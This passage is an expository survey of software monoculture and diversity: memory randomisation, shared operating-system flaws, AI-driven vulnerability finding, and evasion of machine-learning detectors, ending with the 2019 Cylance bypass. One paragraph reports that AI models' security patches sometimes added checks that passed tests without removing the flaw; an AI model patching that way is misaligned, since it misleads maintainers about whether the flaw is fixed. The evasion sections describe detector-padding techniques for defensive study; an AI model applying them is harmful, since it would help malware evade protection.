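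The first half of this advice depended on the second. Birman and Schneider expected attackers who could no longer exploit bad settings to turn to flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture is especially vulnerable to such attacks. They warned that the Air Force's plan carried a serious risk without further defences.

The case for the monoculture rested on a belief about which attacks were common, but the participants saw no data on this. Birman and Schneider thought the US National Security Agency probably had such data. They also noted that a hostile government would not bother with subtle attacks while easy ones still worked, so the attacks of 2007 were a poor guide to later ones.

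Locking down configurations can protect against bad settings without requiring a monoculture. Birman and Schneider wrote that experts could prepare "one or a small number" of approved configurations. An organisation large enough to maintain two properly could get most of that protection and some diversity.

### Random memory layouts

Artificial diversity automatically randomises the internals of each copy of a program while keeping its behaviour the same. It appeals to organisations because they can still buy, teach and manage a single product. Windows Vista used a form called address-space randomisation.

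A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered locations in memory, called addresses. Many exploits use a flaw in how a program handles memory to make it jump to a chosen address and run instructions useful to the attacker. If every copy of the program has the same memory layout, the attacker can find the right address on one machine and use it on all the others.

Address-space randomisation moves large blocks of the program to random positions when it starts. An exploit that contains a fixed address then sends the program to the wrong place, which holds unrelated instructions or data that it cannot run. According to a result cited by Birman and Schneider, the program typically crashes after two to four instructions, and the attacker does not gain control of it.

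This can stop a cascade, because a machine whose database program has crashed does not go on to attack others, but the owner still loses the use of the database. Birman and Schneider considered this an important limitation for the Air Force, since a command system that crashes during a battle may be almost as harmful as one under enemy control.

The protection also depends on how many positions are possible. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested a version for Linux on 32-bit computers, the usual kind at the time. The position that mattered to their attack had 16 random bits, or 65,536 possibilities. An attacker who tries them in turn needs about 32,768 guesses on average. They attacked a web server to which they had added a flaw similar to a real one. Each wrong guess crashed only one part of the server, and the server automatically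 started a replacement with the same layout. They gained control after an average of 216 seconds.

Choosing a new layout after each crash would have helped little. With *n* random bits and a fixed layout, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. If the layout changes after every crash, wrong guesses rule nothing out and the average rises to 2ⁿ. This only doubles the work, as one additional random bit would.

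Adding many more bits is far more effective. At the speed of the 2004 experiment, an attack on 28 random bits would take about ten days on average, and one on 40 bits about 115 years. Shacham and colleagues therefore thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit computers, which have room for many more positions.

A contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave objected that the test conditions were unrealistically favourable. The server accepted 150 connections at once, which other network programs would not normally do. This is a fair criticism of the 216-second figure, but the attack would need just as many guesses against a slower server. Administrators might notice thousands of crashes, as Shacham and colleagues acknowledged. They would then have to either take the server offline, which would deny service to its users, or leave it running, which would give the attacker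 more attempts.

An attacker may also avoid guessing. The Linux system moved each block of memory as a unit, so anyone who learned one address in a block could calculate the rest. Randomisation therefore works only if the program does not leak information about its layout.

Such diversity also does not help when a program works as intended but its design is flawed. Birman and Schneider gave the example of a web standard with an unsafe feature, which every correct implementation has to include. A detector's mistakes are similar, because two copies of an antivirus program with different memory layouts still give the same verdict on the same file.

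### How independent different products are

Using products from different makers avoids some of these limitations if the products have different flaws, but the 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson gives reason for caution. Two or more of their 27 program versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

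About half of the faults found affected more than one program, and the joint failures involved programs from both universities. In one case, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 tests and another to fail on 37 of those same tests.

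Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had originally warned that the results might not apply to other programs, and theirs were small, with at most 1,004 lines of code. They concluded only that using several versions might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predicted, not that it was useless. The 2026 repetition with AI coding agents supports their conclusion.

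These experiments counted accidental failures in programs written to the same specification. Garcia and colleagues studied security flaws in commercial and free operating systems. They took 2,270 vulnerabilities from a US government database, covering 11 systems between 1994 and 2011, and counted how many affected more than one system. They also made a separate count for stripped-down servers, which excluded flaws in optional applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit over a network.

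| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared flaws on stripped-down servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 | 3 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems with a common ancestry share many more flaws. About 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003, so a company would have gained little by running both. Debian and Red Hat come from different suppliers, but they use much of the same software, and almost a third of Debian's flaws also affected Red Hat. Systems from different families shared few flaws or none. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman note that OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003 made the best combination whichever type of flaw mattered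 most.

Some flaws still crossed these boundaries. One affected three versions of Windows and three Unix-like systems, six of the 11 in total. It was in their implementations of TCP, the standard that governs most internet connections, and it let an attacker disable a machine but not take it over. Another flaw, in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, affected five of the 11.

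The count may overstate the danger, because a flaw common to two systems may need a different exploit for each. It may also understate the danger, because the database includes only flaws that someone has found and reported, and sometimes omits an affected system. Garcia and colleagues also cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 US security notices from 2000 to 2010, in which 21% of the vulnerabilities affected more than one supplier. That sample included applications as well as operating systems. Together, the figures suggest that an organisation can obtain real diversity if it checks where its products' code comes from, but cannot assume it has diversity because it uses several brands.

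Even products with entirely different flaws do not always make a network safer. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated attacks on an organisation with 2,003 computers. It compared a monoculture with a network in which each piece of software had ten versions, and varied how often those versions had flaws.

When the ten versions were as likely to have flaws as the single one and the attacker had an exploit for every flaw, diversity made almost no difference to the final damage. With diversity, though, the damage grew gradually as the attacker acquired more exploits, while the monoculture suffered sudden jumps. When the ten versions were half as likely as the single one to have flaws, the attacker compromised 39% fewer applications. That reduction cannot be credited to diversity alone, because the simulation assumed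 that the diverse software was also better made. When the ten versions were twice as likely to have flaws, the damage was one and a half times that of the monoculture.

Diversity was more useful against an attacker with limited resources. In one simulation, a fifth of the versions had flaws, and the attacker could exploit two flawed versions of each program. Ten versions gave no significant benefit, because only about two had flaws and the attacker could exploit both. With a hundred, about 20 had flaws and the attacker could still exploit only two. The benefit grew more slowly after about 60 versions. Few markets have even ten independent products, so an organisation could reach such numbers only by generating versions automatically.

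These results depend on probabilities that Chen and colleagues chose, so the percentages do not predict what would happen in a real company. But the results do support Schneier's concern about quality. A maker that divides its budget among ten versions may produce ten bad ones. Across the simulations, the share of flaws that the attacker could exploit affected the damage to applications more than the number of versions did.

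### One patch for every copy

Patching reduces the number of flaws that an attacker can exploit, and a monoculture is easier to patch. One team can write one patch, and automatic updates can deliver it to every machine, whereas ten different products would need ten teams. Gunderloy thought the comparison with potatoes was misleading because a farmer cannot repair a blighted crop, while Microsoft's programmers could start work on a patch as soon as Slammer appeared.

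Slammer was a poor example of the danger of monoculture, because a patch already existed. A patch protects a machine only if someone finds the flaw in time, the maker fixes it and the owner installs the fix. Announcing the flaw also alerts attackers, and the Witty worm appeared the day after ISS released the fixed version of its software.

By 2026 artificial intelligence had made the first of these steps much faster. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that language models found fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find and repair flaws in important software. By October its scans had produced more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities,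 of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

Repairs did not keep pace with findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 in its public register. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 distinct vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers but had not marked them as fixed, and it had not yet reported another 193. Only 217, about 4%, were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

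Many of the unrepaired findings may be harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. But even a false report takes time to check, and open-source projects often have few people to do it.

The figures also leave out much of the repair work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the register covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Anthropic's model to find flaws in their own products and patch them without any public record. The backlog is therefore good evidence about volunteers and small projects, but weak evidence about the large companies whose products Geer had in mind.

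For a shared open-source component, the backlog weakens the argument that one patch repairs every copy. Every product that includes the component keeps the flaw until the maintainers write that patch, and installing it then takes more time. Poireault's magazine, citing Moody's, reported in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

But a shortage of maintainers is not a good argument for diversity. If ten programs did curl's job, ten groups of maintainers would have to examine reports and write patches. Attackers with similar models can also find a separate flaw in each product more easily. That brings them closer to the attacker in Chen and colleagues' simulations who had an exploit for everything, against whom diversity made almost no difference.

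AI could shorten the backlog if it also wrote reliable patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed some routes to a flaw but left others open, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases cannot show how well AI repairs ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. But in a monoculture, automatic updates would deliver an incomplete patch to every machine, leaving them all with the same flaw.

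## Evasion: making a detector err without breaking it

Evasion means altering a malicious file, web page or message so that a working detector classifies it as harmless. The detector runs as its makers intended, but it computes a score below the threshold and lets the item pass. Evasion can therefore succeed even against a detector that is fully patched and contains no programming errors.

### Evasion and other attacks on detectors

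An exploit depends on a flaw in the software, like the one that let the Witty worm take over computers through their firewalls. An evasive file does not take control of the detector, but causes harm later, when someone opens the file.

Evasion is also harder to repair. ISS could correct the faulty code that Witty exploited without changing how its firewall treated ordinary traffic. When a classifier gives a malicious file a low score, no particular line of code is wrong, and lowering the threshold to catch the file would also flag more harmless ones. The two kinds of attack are not entirely distinct. The CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note about the 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus, as it does for programming errors. But it attributed the problem to a common weakness of machine learning and expected no easy solution.

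In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) explains that a poisoner inserts or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. An evader leaves the training data alone and changes only the input to the finished model. Evasion can still lead to poisoning if a vendor collects an evasive file, wrongly labels it "harmless" and trains the next version on it.

An attacker who already controls a computer can switch off its antivirus program or tamper with the detector's calculations. Administrators may notice that a disabled program has stopped reporting, whereas an evaded one keeps running and reports nothing wrong. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) list three places where a phisher could interfere with a detector of fraudulent websites: the web page, the step that converts the page into features, and the features just before they enter the model.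 They call all three evasion, but only changing the page leaves the detector untouched. Changing the page is also by far the easiest, because phishers write their own pages and need no access to the detector.

### A worked example

The simplest learned detector adds up points for and against a file. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the file has feature *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *wᵢ* be the weight that training gave to that feature. The score is

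*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

where *b* is a starting value. Features that were more common in malware have positive weights, and those more common in harmless software have negative ones. A detector of this kind is linear, which means that each feature adds the same amount whatever else the file contains.

The score *f* can represent log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the file is malicious to the probability that it is harmless. The probability that the file is malicious is then 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, which will serve as the threshold.

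Suppose someone writes a program that steals passwords. The detector's score starts at −1. The program has no valid publisher's signature (+1.5), its code is compressed (+2), and it reads the browser's saved passwords (+1). The total is 3.5, which means a 97% probability that the program is malicious, and the detector flags it.

The author now adds ten harmless-looking items, each with a weight of −0.5, such as passages of text that often appear in commercial software. The program never uses them, so it steals passwords exactly as before, but its score is now 3.5 − 5 = −1.5.

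| Additions | Score | Probability of malice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | Malicious |
| 3 | 2.0 | 88% | Malicious |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | Malicious |
| 8 | −0.5 | 38% | Harmless |
| 10 | −1.5 | 18% | Harmless |

Vendors have good reasons to avoid false alarms, but the higher they set the threshold to do so, the fewer additions an attacker needs. With a threshold of 90%, a score of about 2.2, the program would pass after only three additions.

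The trick works because the detector measures features that correlated with malice in its training files, not malice itself, and the attacker controls some of those features. The attacker cannot remove the password stealer's code for reading passwords without defeating the program's purpose, but can add as much unused text as they like, and the detector cannot tell that the text is irrelevant.

Attackers have to keep the item working. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that a photograph with a little random noise is still recognisable, while a program with arbitrary changes may not run. Similarly, a phishing page must still look like the bank's real page. But malware authors do not need to keep their changes small, because nobody compares the altered program with the original. They can change a thousand bytes as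 long as the malware still works.

Real features are also harder to adjust than those in the example. Adding text to a file changes its size and byte counts, so one alteration may change dozens of features, some in the wrong direction for the attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that even after an attacker calculates feature values that would evade detection, building a program with those values is not trivial.

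Some deployed detectors have closely resembled the example. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, studied Google's phishing page filter, which ran in Chrome and Firefox. The filter added up the weights of 2,130 rules built from 995 features, converted the total to a probability with the same formula and used a threshold of 0.5.

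Padding may have no effect on nonlinear detectors. MalConv, for example, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 malicious files that MalConv detected. Appending up to 100 kilobytes of random data let none of them evade detection, and appending data from harmless files let at most 1% evade it. An attacker has to find changes that affect the particular model's output.

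### Good words

Spammers were evading learned detectors by the early 2000s. Spam filters had begun to learn which words were typical of spam and which of legitimate email, so spammers added legitimate-looking words to their messages. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well this worked.

They trained two common types of linear filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. In the first, naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. A word that appears in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages has a weight of ln(0.01/0.02), or about −0.7. The second, maximum entropy, has the same form, but its weights are set to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible.

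Lowd and Meek then calculated how many words would have to be added to each message to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers had already tried them. The most common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were much more frequent in ordinary writing than in a public collection of spam worked far better, and a spammer could find them without access to the filter.

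A spammer who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed even fewer words. The spammer could add one word at a time to a message that the filter barely classified as spam and see which words changed the verdict. A longer search found the words with the strongest effect.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesswork from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
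| Simple testing | 59 words, after 3,083 test messages | 20 words, after 4,262 |
| Search for the strongest words | 29 words, after 61,982 test messages | 9 words, after 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter performed better in ordinary use, with 31% fewer false negatives. But nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it, because it gave some words very large negative weights. Accuracy on ordinary email was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would resist an attacker.

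Both filters had a false positive rate of 10%, much higher than would be acceptable in a commercial product, although some of these errors were users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a 5% rate and found the filters more vulnerable, which is consistent with the worked example.

Earlier research had assumed that the attacker knew everything about the filter. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to evade it. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Against the strongest word lists, the maximum entropy filter had blocked 99.94% less spam. After retraining on altered messages, it blocked almost as much as it had originally. But the test used the same word lists as the retraining, so it does not show how much spam the filter would have blocked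 if the attacker had used a new list.

### One file or almost any file

A universal bypass is a single alteration that lets almost any malicious item evade a detector. For example, a spammer can add the same set of words common in legitimate mail to any message. The 2019 Cylance bypass is another example.

Linear detectors are especially prone to them. In the worked example, the ten additions subtract 5 points from the score of any program that does not already contain them, so they would hide every such program with a score below 5, including some to which the detector had assigned a 99% probability of being malicious. In a nonlinear detector, the effect of an addition depends on the rest of the file, so an addition that hides one program may not hide another.

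Universal bypasses for nonlinear detectors exist, but they seem harder to find than evasions for single files. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes work by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, who searched for a short sequence of changes that would get any Windows malware past a classifier with high probability. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), most of the defended detectors withstood alterations that an attacker reused across files.

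Even an evasion that hides only one file works against every identical copy of the detector. This resembles a software monoculture, but the damage is limited because the vendor can send every customer a signature for the file once analysts see it. The attacker then has to start again with the next file.

A universal bypass is closer in reach to a worm's exploit, which an attacker can use to deliver any harmful code to any machine with the flaw. The bypass can likewise hide any harmful program from any copy of the detector. Criminals who could not have found it themselves can apply it to their own malware, and a signature for one of their files does not stop the others.

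The comparison is limited because a bypass does not spread by itself. Someone still has to deliver each file and often persuade a user to open it. A bypass therefore causes a correlated failure of many detectors, which becomes a cascade only if the hidden program is itself a worm.

Automation makes the difference between the two kinds of evasion matter less. Lei and colleagues wrote software that altered phishing pages one at a time until Google's filter passed them. It succeeded with every page, took less than a second per page on average, and left the pages looking and working as before. An attacker with such a tool has little need for a universal bypass, and may even prefer the tool because the altered pages need not share a pattern that the vendor could look for.

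### Transfer between different detectors

Under the usual argument for diversity, customers should use different detectors so that a file that evades one will be caught by another. Transfer occurs when an evasion developed on one detector also succeeds against another. The more often this happens, the less protection a second detector gives.

Suppose a company scans its email with one product and its computers with another, and each misses 5% of malware. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of malicious files get past both. But if an attacker alters files until they evade the first product, and 40% of the altered files also evade the second, the share that gets past both is 160 times as high.

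Transfer also lowers the cost of a complete attack. In the earlier example, the attacker spent $100,000 to find a way past each of two products, or $200,000 in total. If the first method has a 40% chance of also working on the second product, the average cost falls to $160,000.

Detectors can make the same mistakes for much the same reason as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Vendors who train on similar files are likely to produce models that rely on similar clues. According to *Phantomware* (2026), an attack on one detector is more likely to transfer to another when the two use similar models and training data. If two antivirus brands license the same engine, an attacker may hardly need transfer.

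In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between two very different types of model. Their target, a random forest, combined the votes of 200 decision trees to classify Windows programs by 30 features. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's classifications, calculated changes that would mislead the network, and tried the same changes on the forest.

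The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of the altered items. The most effective method calculates all the changes in one step, while a ten-step method reached only 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues think the ten-step method fitted its changes too closely to the peculiarities of the neural network, so the changes worked less well on other models.

These rates probably overstate the danger. The forest misclassified 12% of the unaltered items, and the rates seem to include those errors, as well as false alarms on harmless files. The neural network was trained on the forest's answers, which made the two more alike than products from separate companies would normally be. Alevcan and colleagues also changed only the feature values and did not build working programs with those values.

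Studies that altered real files have found much less transfer. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) reports that no more than two of 400 evasions worked on a second model. Salman and colleagues tested three detectors: MalConv, a random forest and a tool that compares files block by block with known malware. Programs altered to evade one detector were generally much less effective at evading the other two. For the block-matching tool, they explain that the earlier blocks still match if an attacker only adds code at the end of a file.

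Web pages altered to evade one detector may also evade another. Lei and colleagues altered pages to evade Google's filter, then tested them on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the antivirus company Bitdefender, without any information about how it worked. Up to 81.25% of the pages got through.

The evidence therefore does not support a single transfer rate, but it suggests that the kind of difference between detectors matters more than the number of brands. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested an automated attacker against several malware detectors and found that the hardest to evade was the only one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. A customer would do best to choose a second detector that examines different features and learned from different data. Still, a criminal with thousands of altered files can profit even if only a few transfer.

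### What attackers actually do

Most academic evasion methods rely on gradients. A gradient shows how quickly a model's score changes as each input changes, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective alterations. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals seldom use gradients because they have easier ways to succeed.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by six researchers, some of whom worked for Meta and the antivirus company Norton, reports a search of a public database of AI incidents that found none in which an attacker had used gradients. The paper also examines data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The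 researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

A 2021 competition provided similar evidence. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few test submissions as possible. The winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on academic methods. However, the winning team was the last to finish and the third-placed team was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers who count only test submissions overlook the time people spend.

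Real detectors are also only part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, each of which combined machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get past all of them. An attacker may get no immediate response and may not know which layer blocked a message.

But the phishing data cannot settle the question, because they covered only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a phisher had used gradients well enough to make a page look clearly harmless to the detector, that page would not have been among the 9,000. The authors accept that they cannot prove attackers do not compute gradients.

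Later work has supported parts of their case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors that monitor network traffic, since outsiders cannot see these detectors' gradients and the detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The argument is less reassuring for a detector that anyone can install. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that the EMBER classifier, long the standard target in academic research, is much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus products. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* similarly found that cloud image-recognition services resisted attacks better than earlier papers had suggested.

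If criminals prefer easy tricks, it matters how much damage those tricks do. *SpacePhish* tested 18 phishing detectors, built from two collections of websites, three types of model and three sets of features. The simulated phisher knew some of the features a detector was likely to use but could not query the detector. The phisher made simple changes to the address or contents of each page. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan repeated the experiment 50 times and reported that these realistic attacks lowered detection by 3–10%.

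Within that range, the results varied widely by detector and by collection. On one collection, a linear detector that used all the features went from catching 86% of phishing pages to 36%, while a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other collection, the changes had no statistically significant effect on the random forest. Some attempts made the pages easier to detect. One detector that looked only at web addresses caught about 56% of the original pages and 84% of the altered ones, because the phisher had guessed wrongly about what would look harmless.

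Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a loss of a few percent still matters when criminals create thousands of phishing sites a day. These attacks take almost no effort, since a phisher can automate them with a few lines of code.

The sceptics' argument is about whether an attack is worth the effort, and as Lowd and Meek pointed out in 2005, that depends on how many people share the detector. A spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter can reasonably send 100,000 test messages to find the right words. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages may be too many. An elaborate attack that would make no sense against one company's own detector may be worthwhile against a product with millions of users, and if it yields a universal bypass, only one person has to do the difficult part.

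In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025) report a case in which gradients would have been worth the effort, though they agree that such methods are rarely the easiest way to attack a system. Gmail used a model to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable malware scanner. By changing a few bytes, the researchers could make the model choose the wrong scanner, and they got malicious files past Gmail's whole detection system without having to fool the right one. They could calculate the changes on their own copy of the model because Google had published it as open-source software. Google has since deployed a more resistant version.

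## The 2019 universal bypass of Cylance's antivirus

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a universal bypass for CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around machine learning. They added text from a popular computer game to the end of malicious programs, and the product classified most of them as harmless. They used no gradients and described themselves as "not AI experts". Most of what outsiders know about the product's design comes from their account, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

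### A model that needed few updates

Cylance sold its model as a way to avoid the constant updates that signatures require. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company said its product could detect malicious files two years before they existed. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the company had trained the model on about a billion files and retrained it only about every six months. Customers had to update their software only if they wanted the latest features and improvements. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, quotes the company's promise that AI could predict attacks "weeks, months, or even years ahead of a campaign".

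Cylance raised $120 million in 2018, and BlackBerry bought it the following year for $1.4 billion. Vice ranked Cylance about eighth among companies that protect office computers and similar devices.

Some evidence supported the promise. In a test that Cylance commissioned from the laboratory SE Labs, a 2015 version of the product detected ransomware and other malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. But the people who wrote that malware had presumably not designed it to evade this model. The test showed that an old model could recognise new malware, not that it could withstand an attacker who had studied it. Infrequent retraining also lets an attacker who finds an evasion keep using it until the model changes.

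### How the detector computed a score

Ashkenazy and Zini bought a copy of the product and reverse-engineered it on their own computers. Its log recorded a score for every file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless, so an attacker had to raise a malicious file's score to evade detection. They also found a way to run the scoring component by itself, which let them score any file.

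The detector first measured properties of the file, such as how many sections it had and how many of the functions it called could inject code into other programs. It then compared each property with stored values. For example, it checked the date in the file's header against 3,523 ranges of dates, each of which had instructions to raise or lower one or more features. The detector also looked up every piece of text in the file in a large table and adjusted the features whenever it found a match.

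The result was a list of 7,000 numbers. Permeh told Vice that the engine looked at four million features. Both figures may be right if, as the researchers supposed, Cylance started with a much larger set and kept the 7,000 most informative features.

A small neural network turned these numbers into a score. If *x* is the list of 7,000 features, the calculation has the form

*h*₁ = *g*(*Ax*), *h*₂ = *g*(*Bh*₁), *f*(*x*) = *g*(*Ch*₂)

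where *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of weights fixed by training, and *g* squeezes each number into a limited range. The first step reduces the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, the second combines those into another 256, and the third produces a single score between −1 and +1, which the log showed multiplied by 1,000. The three tables hold 7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 weights, or about 1.86 million.

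A second mechanism could override the network. Cylance had stored descriptions of a few dozen families of programs, some to allow and some to block. The product calculated how far a file's features were from each description, and if the file was close enough to one, the product used that family's verdict instead of the network's. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this list of exceptions to correct errors quickly without rebuilding the model.

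### Why text from a game raised the score

The researchers first considered making malware resemble a program on the list of exceptions, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of which are very hard to change in a working program. They then looked for a few features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the network. Text was the obvious candidate, since adding it to a file need not affect how the program runs.

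They still had to find out which text the network treated as a sign that a file was safe, because the model stored it only as hashes. One entry in the list of exceptions named a well-known online game, so they bought the game and added text from its main program to a malicious file, which raised the score almost to the maximum. About 60 kilobytes of the text was enough.

The network had learned to associate this text with harmless programs, so enough of it outweighed the signs of malice in the rest of the file, much as spammers' good words had done in email. Because Cylance's network was nonlinear, it could have learned to ignore such text in a file that otherwise looked malicious, but it had not done so for most of the files the researchers tried.

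How the network acquired this bias is uncertain. Ashkenazy and Zini conjectured that Cylance first made an exception for the game because the detector kept flagging it, and later retrained the network until it classified the game correctly. The retraining might have made the network give too much weight to the game's text as a sign that a file was harmless. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* presented this conjecture as the established cause. Permeh came close to accepting part of the conjecture when he told Vice that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files.

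The researchers found the right text by following their guess, which is some evidence for it. But they reported in September that text from many other games worked just as well. An exception for one game cannot be the whole explanation unless the list of exceptions also covered the others. A simpler possibility is that Cylance's training files included many harmless games and little malware containing similar text. The network would then have learned to treat such text as a sign that a file was harmless, even if Cylance had added no exception for games.

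### How often it worked

The most quoted result concerns Mimikatz, a hacking tool that extracts passwords from Windows. The researchers changed a single byte, which got it past many competing products, but Cylance's detector still recognised it as malicious, with a score of −852. After they added the game's text, the score rose to +999. Vice gave the scores as −799 and 998, perhaps for a different copy of the tool.

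Ashkenazy and Zini then tried the method on the Center for Internet Security's ten leading malware samples for May 2019 and reported success with all of them. The effect was weaker for some programs than for Mimikatz. According to Vice, the score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1000 to 545, which was still high enough to pass.

The researchers also tested 384 malicious files from online repositories. Vice reported that about 84% evaded detection, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus* reported over 83%. The researchers' own article gives 88.54%, or 340 files. The difference probably comes from the amount of text added to the files. The researchers wrote that adding more text raised the scores further, and their average score after the change was 750, compared with 630 in Vice's account. Carnegie Mellon University's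 CERT Coordination Center recorded a rate of about 85%.

Cylance told CERT that the bypass had worked on only 50% of the files in its internal tests. CERT's note does not describe those files, so the two rates are hard to compare. Neither set of files necessarily resembled the malware customers were receiving at the time.

CERT concluded that an attacker would need little effort to find a successful bypass at either rate. Suppose an attacker has five malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of passing once the text is added. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The attacker can buy a copy of the product and test all five on it before using any of them.

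### The patch and the home edition

Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the analysis, the bypass and the article together took about a week. He and Zini published on Thursday 18 July. Cylance's first response, sent to SecurityWeek, was that it was investigating whether the bypass was real or the researchers had misconfigured the product.

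By 21 July BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had confirmed the problem. The company said it had fixed its cloud scoring service and would release new software for customers' machines in the next few days. CERT published its note, VU#489481, on 1 August, and said that any product connected to Cylance's services should have installed the patch automatically from 21 July. Cylance's statement suggests that the copies on customers' machines, which were the ones an attacker could study, received it slightly later. On 2 August the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, alerted administrators to the note in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

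Cylance added checks to the part of the program that reads files, so that manipulation would not affect the score. It also altered the model to detect when certain features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

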